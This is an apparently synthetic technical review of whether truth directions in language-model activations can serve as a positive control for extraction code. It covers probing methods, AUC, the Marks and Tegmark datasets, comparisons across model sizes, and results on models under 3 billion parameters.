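# True/false statements as a positive control for activation extraction in small language models

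## Positive controls, activation extraction and truth directions

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each input token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Much of interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, consists of recording activations and looking for structure in them. The recording code is easy to get wrong, so a careful researcher first runs it on a question with a known answer, a test that laboratory scientists call a positive control.

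One candidate for the known result that a positive control needs is the truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true statements score higher than false ones. Researchers have reported such directions in models with seven billion or more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People who debug extraction code would rather use a model with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, because it loads quickly and takes little compute to run. Results from larger models do not show whether the direction separates true from false statements clearly enough in a model that small.

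### From text to a fitted direction

An extraction pipeline is the code that feeds text to a model, records chosen activations and passes them to an analysis. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe their pipeline. A tokenizer splits a statement into h tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector of d numbers, giving a table with h rows and d columns. This table is the starting state of the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The researcher picks a layer and stores one row of the table at that layer, usually the last token's, with the label "true" or "false".

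The researchers chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, where each statement is represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. Extracting activations for about 45,000 statements took less than two hours on a single graphics card. Fitting a direction to the stored vectors and testing it on held-out statements can then be done without running the model.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports extracting activations at the last token. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into a prompt with a false one, one token and layer at a time, and checked whether the model's verdict changed. Copying had an effect at the statement's final word and the period after it, so they extracted activations at the period.

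Existing software handles most of the activation extraction. Marks and Tegmark's public code takes a model, a list of layers and a list of datasets in one command and writes the activations to disk. TransformerLens is an open-source library for the same purpose. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows a single call that runs the model and returns every recorded activation, such as the residual stream after a given block, labelled by name.

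Extraction errors tend to go unnoticed. The activations are stored in an array indexed by statement, token position and coordinate, and any position within range yields d numbers. If a program takes the wrong row, or pairs the vectors with the labels in the wrong order, the fitting step still runs and prints an accuracy. A developers' comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, a listing of the library's source code, calls the tracking of indexes and dimensions its "biggest footgun and source of bugs". Layer numbers also differ between libraries. The list of states in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* can begin with the embeddings, the vectors from before any layer has run, so its entry 5 and TransformerLens's block 5 are not the same layer.

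### What a positive control must do

Schneider (2025), in *The controls that got out of control*, defines a positive control as a treatment known to produce an expected outcome, which verifies that the experiment works as intended. A negative control is a case where the outcome should not occur. For code, both ideas apply to a single test, in which the effect must appear when the procedure works and disappear when it doesn't.

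People more easily forget to check that a test rejects empty cases than that it accepts genuine ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where a common test of a simplified model is whether its variables predict their own future. The paper applied this test to a model that maps every state to zero. Since zero predicts zero perfectly, the empty model passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The paper measures three rates: the share of genuine cases a test accepts, the share of empty cases it accepts, and how often a separate test of the claim's consequences supports what it accepted. A truth test that passes on working code shows only that it accepts a genuine case, and it may still accept an empty one.

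How much the score drops depends on the fault. If the code randomly pairs vectors with the wrong labels, the score falls to chance and the control exposes the error. If the code reads layer 13 instead of layer 12, the control will probably still pass, since Marks and Tegmark found that their results varied little across a wide range of middle layers. The control can miss this kind of error even in a large model where the truth direction is not in doubt.

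A control can also show that activations were read at an unsuitable token position. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six measurements on model internals that returned "a plausible number instead of an error". One tested whether a direction lies inside a subspace (a lower-dimensional slice of activation space) associated with moral content. At the token just before the model's answer, held-out moral directions, which should lie largely inside the subspace, scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for another direction at that token would have looked like evidence that it lay outside the subspace, even though the method could not have detected a direction inside it.

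According to Schneider, the usual explanation for a failed control is a flaw in the set-up, but sometimes the accepted knowledge behind the control is wrong. Schneider's examples are failed negative controls. For instance, Thomas Cech's group saw RNA splice itself in a tube that lacked the cell extract supposed to do the splicing, and so discovered that RNA can act as a catalyst. A failed truth test in a small model is ambiguous in the same way. The accepted knowledge comes from models many times larger, so a low score may mean that the code is broken or that the small model has only a weak truth direction.

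### Probes, directions and AUC

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the statement as true if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts them step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean from final-token activations, trains a logistic probe without a constant term on 70 percent of a dataset and tests it on the other 30 percent.

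The difference-in-means direction needs no training at all. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of an activation x is the product θᵀx. Marks and Tegmark call this "mass-mean" probing. They also give a corrected score, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its own class. The correction discounts directions in which statements vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to truth. For normally distributed data in which both classes share one covariance, it yields the same direction as logistic regression.

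The AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as one half. It requires no threshold, and chance is 0.5.

In a two-dimensional example, four true statements have activations (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and four false ones have activations (1, 2), (−3, −2), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5). The means are μ⁺ = (1, 0) and μ⁻ = (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), and the score is twice the first coordinate. The true statements score 6, −2, 3 and 1, and the false ones score 2, −6, −1 and −3. The true statement has the higher score in 13 of the 16 true–false pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

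The problem is the long spread along the diagonal, which might represent topic. Here Σ has 2.125 on its diagonal and 1.875 off it, and Σ⁻¹θ is (4.25, −3.75). With these weights, the true statements score 5.25, 3.25, 8.25 and 0.25, and every false statement scores below zero, so the AUC is now 1. Two people can therefore report quite different separation from the same stored vectors if they use different weights.

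Reversing the sign of θ would give an uncorrected AUC of 3/16. An AUC near 0 therefore means that the scores separate the two classes well but rank them in reverse order, so it would be a mistake to read it as "no signal".

The corrected form uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when the matrix is estimated from fewer statements than there are coordinates. The smaller truth datasets have a few hundred statements, while a typical model has a thousand or more coordinates. The code must then use an approximate inverse, and the choice of approximation can affect the score. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when testing on the dataset that supplied the direction, and plain θ elsewhere.

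Some work on small models fits a truth direction to minimal pairs, each a true and a false sentence that differ in one content word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the pair "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's cancels the shared topic. Vicidomini calls the dominant direction of many such differences the single axis, as opposed to a full probe, which can weigh every coordinate.

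This design includes a case where the effect must vanish. If every sentence ends in a period and the code reads the activation at the period, both members of a pair have the same vector before the first layer runs, so the AUC at layer 0 must be 0.500. When Vicidomini omitted the period, making the answer word the last token, the AUC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models.

At higher levels, where the right value is not fixed in advance, the result needs another basis for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on many randomised versions of the model. Vicidomini instead swaps the true and false labels at random within pairs and repeats the entire analysis, including the search for the best layer. In both cases the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random runs and k is the number that scored at least as well as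 the real run.

### The datasets

Marks and Tegmark assembled the statements that most later work reuses. They wanted simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous sentences, so that a failure to separate true statements from false ones would reflect how the model represents truth and have little to do with how difficult the facts are.

| Dataset | Template or source | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
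| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | 354 |
| larger_than | x is larger than y. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | x is smaller than y. | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. (true) | 1,980 |
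| neg_cities | cities with "not" | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) | 1,496 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | sp_en_trans with "not" | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. (true) | 354 |
| counterfact_true_false | factual claims adapted from CounterFact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) | 31,960 |

The cities all have more than 500,000 inhabitants. Each appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, chosen so that the country name alone doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words. The comparisons use the number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 words and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

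A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated with "not". In this collection, only cities and sp_en_trans have negated versions. For the number comparisons, smaller_than provides the opposite statements.

CounterFact's statements cover many relations and often concern obscure people. Marks and Tegmark class it among their uncurated datasets, where some sentences are ambiguous or malformed. A model may also lack some of the facts. The know-rate is the share of tested facts that a model completes correctly when prompted. Vicidomini counts a fact as known if the right answer appears in the first eight tokens of the model's most likely continuation. This gives a lower bound, since a model may have learned the fact but continue the sentence in another way.

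The curated sets look close to ideal as a control. Their labels are beyond dispute, the data and code are public, and there is a published positive result for the LLaMA-2 models to compare with. Their weakness for small models is that Marks and Tegmark chose statements their own models were very likely to understand, and the smallest of those models had seven billion parameters.

### Four results that pass for "clean linear separation"

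The phrase covers at least four findings, and they do not stand or fall together.

**Visible clusters.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. If true and false statements form two clusters when plotted along the top two components, truth is among the largest sources of variation in the dataset. This is a strong condition that depends as much on the data as on the model, so a plot without clusters is poor evidence that truth is missing from the activations. In the interactive charts that Marks and Tegmark published alongside *The Geometry of Truth*, a dataset of claims about companies forms no true and false clusters, because its top components mostly encode which of three templates a sentence follows. Diverse datasets of this kind can still show some separation when plotted along the components of the cities dataset.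 The choice of token also matters. When activations come from the final word instead of the period, the plot sometimes groups sentences by that word, so that all sentences ending in "China" appear together whether they are true or false.

**Held-out accuracy on one dataset.** A probe is trained on most of a dataset and classifies the rest. It can succeed where PCA shows no separation, because the labels help it find a direction with little variance. It can also succeed by detecting something other than truth, such as differences in wording. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point. For truth datasets, one such control is the text-only floor, which is the score a classifier reaches from the wording alone. *How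 High Is 0.6?* (2026) computes this floor from short word sequences.

The control tests the extraction code, so the probe doesn't have to detect truth. A probe that detected which names often occur together would also work, provided it scored well with sound code and its score collapsed with broken code. A high text-only floor spoils the control, because activations that carry little beyond the wording could then pass.

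In a **transfer test**, the researcher trains a probe on one dataset, such as cities, and tests it on another, such as sp_en_trans. Quirks of a single template no longer help the probe, so success is better evidence that it detects something general, like truth. Failure is harder to interpret as a check on the extraction code, because the vectors may be correct even if true and false statements separate along different directions in the two datasets. If those directions are opposed, accuracy falls below chance.

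**A causal effect on the model's answers.** Marks and Tegmark gave their models two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a third to label. While the model processed the third, they added the probe's direction to its activations, scaled so that the average false statement would land on the average true one. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and for false statements without any interference, and PD* the average for false statements with the direction added. The effect is

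(PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths.

Classification accuracy does not predict the size of the effect. On LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression and difference-in-means directions fitted to cities classified the Spanish translations about equally well, but the effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for difference-in-means. A difference-in-means direction fitted to text with no factual content, which differed only in whether the final word was likely or unlikely, reached 0.70, although probes trained on that text were poor classifiers of truth. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they cannot explain.

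The causal test also tests code that writes activations into the model, which a pipeline that only reads them does not need. It also requires a model that can do the labelling task. If a small model is about as likely to answer TRUE for false statements as for true ones, PD⁺ − PD⁻ is close to zero, and the ratio can take almost any value whether or not the extraction was correct.

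## Comparisons across model sizes

The claim that the truth direction becomes clearer in larger models comes from Marks and Tegmark. They compared three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), and concluded that language models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". They base their argument about size on visible clusters and transfer at all three sizes, and on causal effects at 13B and 70B. They do not base it on held-out accuracy on a single dataset, which is probably what someone testing extraction code would measure first.

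### LLaMA-2 at three sizes

The model sizes differ most clearly on the number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark pooled the larger_than and smaller_than datasets and plotted the activations along their top two principal components. In the 7B model, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, each dataset separates into true and false statements, but the true statements of one lie on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70B model, the true statements of both datasets lie on the same side.

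Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features and that larger ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. The 7B plot by itself supports the narrower conclusion that the choice of number words accounts for more of the variation in these statements than truth does.

Marks and Tegmark propose that the directions are opposite at 13B because a model can represent two features at once. One feature correlates with truth in both datasets, while the second correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. In the number comparisons, whether the first number is larger is an obvious example of the second kind.

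A simplified calculation shows how much depends on which feature is stronger. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 in larger_than and −1 in smaller_than. The product ts is then 1 whenever the first number is the larger, whatever the sentence claims. Suppose that the activation contains

a·t·u + b·t·s·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, a is the strength of truth and b is the strength of number order. The difference-in-means direction is 2(au + bv) for larger_than and 2(au − bv) for smaller_than, and the product of the two is 4(a² − b²). If b is greater than a, the directions are opposed, and a direction fitted to larger_than misclassifies every statement in smaller_than. If a is greater than b, it classifies them all correctly. A slight change in the balance between two features can therefore move transfer accuracy from 0 to 1, and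 a dramatic difference between two model sizes may come from a small difference in their activations. Fitting one direction to both datasets together cancels the number-order part and leaves 2au.

*How High Is 0.6?* lists some of the transfer accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for difference-in-means directions. Chance is 0.5.

| Fitted to | Tested on | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than + smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.97 | 0.97 |
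| cities + neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| cities | neg_cities | 0.75 | 0.37 |

A direction fitted to both number datasets classifies Spanish translations equally well at the two model sizes. Marks and Tegmark report more than 95 percent accuracy for this transfer with every probing method they tried. The 13B model therefore has a direction that works across unrelated topics, even though its true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two number datasets.

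Transfer from larger_than alone to smaller_than has an accuracy of 0.07 at 13B, an almost complete reversal, and 0.55 at 70B, which is little better than guessing and would be consistent with two features of about equal strength. The 70B result is hard to guess from the 70B plot, where the datasets seem to share a direction. Accuracy from cities to neg_cities is lower in the larger model, the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about scale.

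Averaged over Marks and Tegmark's test sets, probes transferred better in the larger models. The choice of probe mattered more at 7B, where the difference-in-means direction did worse than both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction separating statements from their opposites without using truth labels. At 13B and 70B the three methods were about equally accurate. Difference-in-means is the easiest of the three to compute, but it was the least reliable for transfer at the smallest size tested, which is a reason to run a logistic probe alongside it in a small model.

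The causal effects, where 1 means the model's verdict switches completely, do not grow uniformly with size either. From 13B to 70B, the effect of the logistic-regression direction fitted to cities rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while that of the difference-in-means direction fitted to the same statements fell from 0.77 to 0.58. For the difference-in-means direction fitted to both number datasets, the effect rose from 0.26 to 0.66. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted each direction from true statements to make the model label them FALSE. With the logistic-regression direction from cities, this effect rose from 0.19 to 0.99, but with the difference-in-means direction it barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89.

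The best token to read can also differ between model sizes. Marks and Tegmark copied activations between prompts and found that the 7B and 13B models stored information about the whole statement at the closing period. The 70B model did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. The best position may also change below 7B, so a low score at the period in a 1B model could mean that the information is at another token.

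### Transfer to negated statements in Llama models

The next comparison covers more models but only one kind of transfer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted and the labels reversed. The six topics were cities, Spanish translations, animal classes, chemical symbols, the home countries of inventors and general scientific facts.

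They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference-in-means, a linear support vector machine (which fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes) and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 6 |
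| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks, and the table supports this explanation over one based on size alone. One 7B model succeeds on four more topics than another, and Llama-3.1-8B matches the older LLaMA-2-13B. At 70B, the instruction-tuned model succeeds on one more topic than the base model.

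However, the success criterion makes the counts hard to interpret. An AUC of 0.51 counts as a success and 0.49 as a failure, although they are practically the same. An AUC of 0.02 also counts as a failure, although it means that true and false statements are cleanly separated in reverse order. LLaMA-2-7B could therefore have a count of zero even if its activations cleanly separate true from false affirmative statements, and perhaps negated ones too. A researcher who trained and tested a probe only on affirmative statements might have found no problem with this model.

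The choice of layer is another reason for doubt. Bao and colleagues took activations from one layer per model, the one where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each class. Llama-3.1-8B had a clear peak at layer 12. In LLaMA-2-7B, only the Spanish translations produced a peak, so for the other five topics there was little reason to prefer the chosen layer to its neighbours.

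Comparing models at one layer can mislead because the relation between affirmative and negated statements changes with depth. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that cities and neg_cities separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction later on. Bao and colleagues read that model at layer 13, where many AUCs might be close to 0.5, the line between success and failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a similar pattern, in which probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well in the middle layers. Two models of different sizes may go through the same stages at different depths. Only a test at every layer would show whether the smaller model never reaches the last stage or reaches it later.

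Bao and colleagues give exact figures for held-out accuracy on one dataset, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. All four probes reached an AUC of 1.0 on statements about animal classes. With random weights in place of the model's trained ones, the AUC fell to 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for difference-in-means. A positive control should produce this kind of contrast, but the transfer results do not show whether it is as sharp in a model one-eighth the size.

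### Switching answers in Qwen and Gemma

Smaller models appear in a causal experiment. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, studied instruction-tuned models from two families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B, and Google's Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B. They asked each model to say "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes. Then they removed a direction from the model's activations and asked again. If r is a direction of length one, the new activation is

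x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

which has no component left along r. They did this at every layer and every token. The answer-switching rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether more than one direction has this effect. They trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions to switch the answers without changing the model's responses to unrelated instructions. They then drew 64 random mixtures with non-negative weights from each set and averaged the rate over them. The "cone" in the paper's title is the set of all such mixtures.

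| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

A single direction works about as well in the smallest models as in the largest. Performance differs only when the set has more than one direction, and a positive control needs just one. This is the most encouraging result so far for using small models, since it comes from models with two and three billion parameters.

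The decline with more directions may partly reflect the search procedure. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate is 45.1 percent for two directions and 78.9 percent for four. If mixtures of four work that well, some pair among them would probably beat 45.1 percent, which suggests that the search for two directions missed better ones. The low rates therefore don't show that small models lack further directions of this kind.

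It is also unclear whether the single direction is a truth direction. Yu and colleagues removed directions while the model processed true statements, for which the correct answer is "Yes". Removing a direction that makes the model agree with whatever it reads would switch those answers too. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared the trained directions with the difference-in-means direction, which researchers commonly use to read truth from activations. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.12 and 0.23 for the first direction of each set and practically 0 for the rest. Directions that reliably switch answers can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction.

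In the causal experiment, single directions had the strongest effect between 60 and 75 percent of the way through the models, whereas Bao and colleagues found the best separation at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, less than 40 percent of the way through. Someone who reads activations at the causal experiment's best layer might therefore be well past the point where the classes are furthest apart.

The paper describes its model sizes inconsistently. Its limitations section gives a range of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the results cover 2B to 14B. The same section reports that smaller models had lower switching rates and that true and false statements separated less clearly in their PCA plots, especially in later layers. The switching rates were lower only for sets of several directions. The appendix includes plots for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B but not for any of the smaller models, so readers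 cannot check the claim about weaker separation. That claim is still the only statement about visible clusters below 7B in any of these three papers.

### Extrapolating to one billion parameters

The smallest LLaMA-2 model has 7B parameters, so any conclusion about a 1B model extrapolates far below the series. The largest model, at 70B, is ten times the size of the smallest, while a 0.5B model is one-fourteenth the size of the smallest. Three sizes are too few to show whether a trend continues below 7B, levels off or ends in an abrupt failure.

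It is also unclear what one would extrapolate to smaller models. The weaknesses reported at 7B were in a plot of two pooled datasets, in average transfer, which was lower, and in transfer to negated statements, which failed in Bao and colleagues' test. A control that trains and tests a probe on affirmative statements about cities does not depend on any of these, so one could accept all of Marks and Tegmark's findings about scale and still expect a 1B model to pass it.

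Parameter count is a poor guide across families because training differs, as the gap between Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B indicates. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds something similar in benchmark scores. The paper compares models of increasing size within a family and divides the change in their score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by the change in their score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. A negative ratio means that one score rises while the other falls. In 14 families the ratio is negative among small models and positive among large ones, but the size at which it changes sign varies sixtyfold between families. In Phi and Qwen3, which the paper classes as trained on curated data, the sign changes at or below the smallest model tested. These benchmarks score answers and do not directly measure activations, but the results are a reason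 to doubt that truth becomes readable at the same parameter count in every family.

Larger models also know more facts. The models Yu and colleagues tested answered nearly all the statements correctly before any intervention, and Marks and Tegmark had chosen easy statements for LLaMA-2. Missing knowledge therefore explains little in the causal experiment and probably not much in the LLaMA-2 series, but it could explain a good deal in a 1B model. Vicidomini compared fourteen models from six families and found that the larger the share of facts a model cannot produce, the wider the gap between a full probe and the single axis. A small model may have a weak single axis because it never learned many of the facts, even if it represents the truth of the others well.

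One could separate the two explanations by comparing models only on facts that all of them complete correctly. Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Bao and colleagues filtered their statements this way. The number comparisons avoid the problem of missing facts, but a small model may be bad at comparing numbers written as words.

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences in training. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), a method that scores answers to benchmark questions was 70.33 percent accurate on Gemma-2-2B and 78.36 percent on Gemma-2-9B. On the chat versions of LLaMA-2, it was 65.98 percent accurate at 7B and 70.23 percent at 13B. Accuracy rose modestly with size in both families, but it was still clearly higher on Gemma-2-2B than on the 7B LLaMA-2 model. The method uses signals from the feed-forward part of each layer instead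 of a direction in the residual stream, and the benchmark questions are harder than statements like "The city of Paris is in France".

The Pythia models cover a much wider range of sizes, and they come close to isolating the effect of size because their developers trained them all on the same data in the same order. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The probes' advantage over chance grew with each increase in size. However, they were trained to detect roughly whether the model knows a fact it is about to recall, which is related to but different from whether a given statement is true. The second-smallest model is also twenty times the size of the smallest, so the results don't show where between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters the signal becomes usable.

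*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fills part of that gap for another property. It tests whether probes can read from the activations which items a prompt had paired with each other. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy ended at or barely above chance. From one billion parameters upward, it was between 0.65 and 0.71. If truth followed the same pattern, a 0.5B model might fail a control that a 1B model from the same family passes, and going from 1B to 7B would gain little. But keeping track of pairs within a prompt is a different task from recalling which country a city is in, so the size thresholds may differ.

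## Direct measurements in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters

A few people have measured how well true and false statements separate in small models, so the case for a control need not depend only on extrapolation. One web tutorial uses the curated datasets with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The other measurements use harder facts, and most come from Vicidomini's preprint.

### The curated datasets on Qwen2.5-0.5B

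*Tutorial* is a web page for lmprobe, a software library for training probes. It uses six of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, with activations from all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. At each layer, the code trains a logistic probe on a random 80 percent of a dataset and tests it on the other 20 percent. It then keeps the best result across layers.

| Dataset | Statements tested (approx.) | Best layer | Accuracy |
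|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 297 | 9 | 95.6% |
| neg_cities | 296 | 12 | 96.6% |
| sp_en_trans | 70 | 10 | 100% |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 71 | 9 | 100% |
| larger_than | 393 | 10 | 100% |
| smaller_than | 393 | 0 | 100% |

By this measure, curated true and false statements separate cleanly in a 0.5B model. The accuracies are slightly inflated because the code picks the best layer using the same statements it uses for the final score. With about 300 test statements, the standard error of an accuracy near 96 percent is a little over one point, so picking the best of 24 layers might add a point or two, which is too little to raise a failing score to 95.6 percent.

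The random split is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and the split often puts one of them in the training set and the other in the test set. Because the two statements have opposite labels, a probe that memorised city names would tend to get the test statement wrong. Wording is also an unlikely explanation, since *How High Is 0.6?* finds that wording alone predicts the labels at close to chance on most truth datasets.

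A linear probe can solve smaller_than by giving each number word a weight that reflects its size, with opposite signs for the two positions in the sentence. The probe reached 100 percent at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so a test on this dataset would not detect extraction code that reads too early a layer. The page's summary says accuracy is 100 percent from layer 0 onward on both number datasets, but this conflicts with the best layer of 10 for larger_than. The page's code picks a later layer only if its score is strictly higher, so accuracy on larger_than must have been below 100 percent before layer 10. Cities is more useful as a control because accuracy rises sharply around layer 7 and stays high through the middle layers, so reading too early a layer would visibly lower the score.

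Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of probe. On the cities dataset at layer 9, ridge regression and a support vector machine came within about one point of logistic regression, but the difference-in-means direction was only about 70 percent accurate. Someone who ran only difference-in-means, the simplest method to code, could easily conclude that the extraction was broken.

Such a shortfall could occur even if the direction is right. Each statement's score also depends on its city, and if lmprobe omits the covariance correction, that variation could make the two classes overlap.

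*Tutorial* covers a single model and includes no transfer test and no run with shuffled labels. It is software documentation, and nobody has reviewed it as research. It is therefore weak evidence on whether these datasets separate in models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, but it is easy to check because the activations for all 7,600 statements are public and the analysis runs without a graphics card. A developer can also extract activations for the same statements from the same model and compare them with the public ones number by number, which tests the code without any assumption about truth.

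### How Vicidomini fits the single axis

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, wrote the July 2026 preprint alone. Boaz Nadler, who wrote *Truth is Universal* with two other researchers, commented on an earlier version of its first part. The code is public, but the results come only from Vicidomini's own runs. All fourteen models have roughly three billion parameters or fewer.

Vicidomini used 250 minimal pairs from CounterFact and, for one model, 45 hand-written pairs about familiar facts. Both sentences in each pair are affirmative, which Vicidomini chose because "not" would add a difference in polarity and shift the position of every later token. The code reads the activation at the closing period.

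For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation of the true sentence minus that of the false one. These differences form the rows of a matrix D. A singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix as

D = USVᵀ

and the first column of V is the single axis. It is the direction v of length one that maximises

Σᵢ (dᵢᵀv)²

In other words, it is the direction along which the two members of a pair differ most, summed over all pairs.

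The axis doesn't depend on which member of each pair is true, because swapping them turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which has the same square. Vicidomini therefore needs labels only to decide which end of the axis counts as true, and makes that decision on the training pairs. Someone still has to know the facts to write the pairs.

Squaring can also make the single axis differ from the difference-in-means direction. Suppose four pairs have the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0), and every true sentence scores higher than its false partner along that direction. The SVD picks the direction with the largest sum of squares. That sum is 4 for the first coordinate and 36 for the second, so the SVD gives (0, 1), along which half of the pairs point each way. If the differences were (3, 1) and (3, −1), both methods would give the first coordinate. The single axis therefore works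 only if truth is the largest difference within pairs, and a low score doesn't rule out a usable truth direction.

Pairs with large differences count for more in a sum of squares. To check whether a few of them dominated the fit, Vicidomini rescaled all differences to the same length in four models and fitted the axis again. In each model, the new axis was nearly parallel to the old one, with cosines from 0.966 to 0.984, and the AUC changed by at most 0.016.

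The evaluation uses five-fold cross-validation. The code divides the pairs into five groups and scores each group with an axis fitted on the other four. For the 250 CounterFact pairs, each fit uses 200 pairs and each test uses 50. Both sentences of a pair stay in the same group, because splitting them would put the same topic in the training and test sets. The full probe is a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights, fitted and tested on the same groups. The AUC compares every true sentence with every false one, including sentences from different pairs. This is harder than picking the true sentence within each pair, where the shared topic would cancel out.

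The preprint is inconsistent about how the layer was chosen. According to its methods section, Vicidomini chose the layer on the training pairs, but the caption of the main results table defines the best layer as the one with the highest held-out AUC. If the caption is right, the scores are biased slightly upward.

Vicidomini measured know-rate on 200 CounterFact prompts per model. He treats the result as a lower bound, but it can also overstate what a model knows. For example, a model that completes most sentences about a person's mother tongue with "English" will sometimes be right without knowing anything about the person.

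### Fourteen models on CounterFact

The first five models in the table have between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The two Granite models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 400 million in the smaller model and 800 million in the larger.

| Model | Best layer | Known facts (of 200) | Single-axis AUC | Full-probe AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
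| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13 of 24 | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 of 16 | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 9 of 16 | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 |
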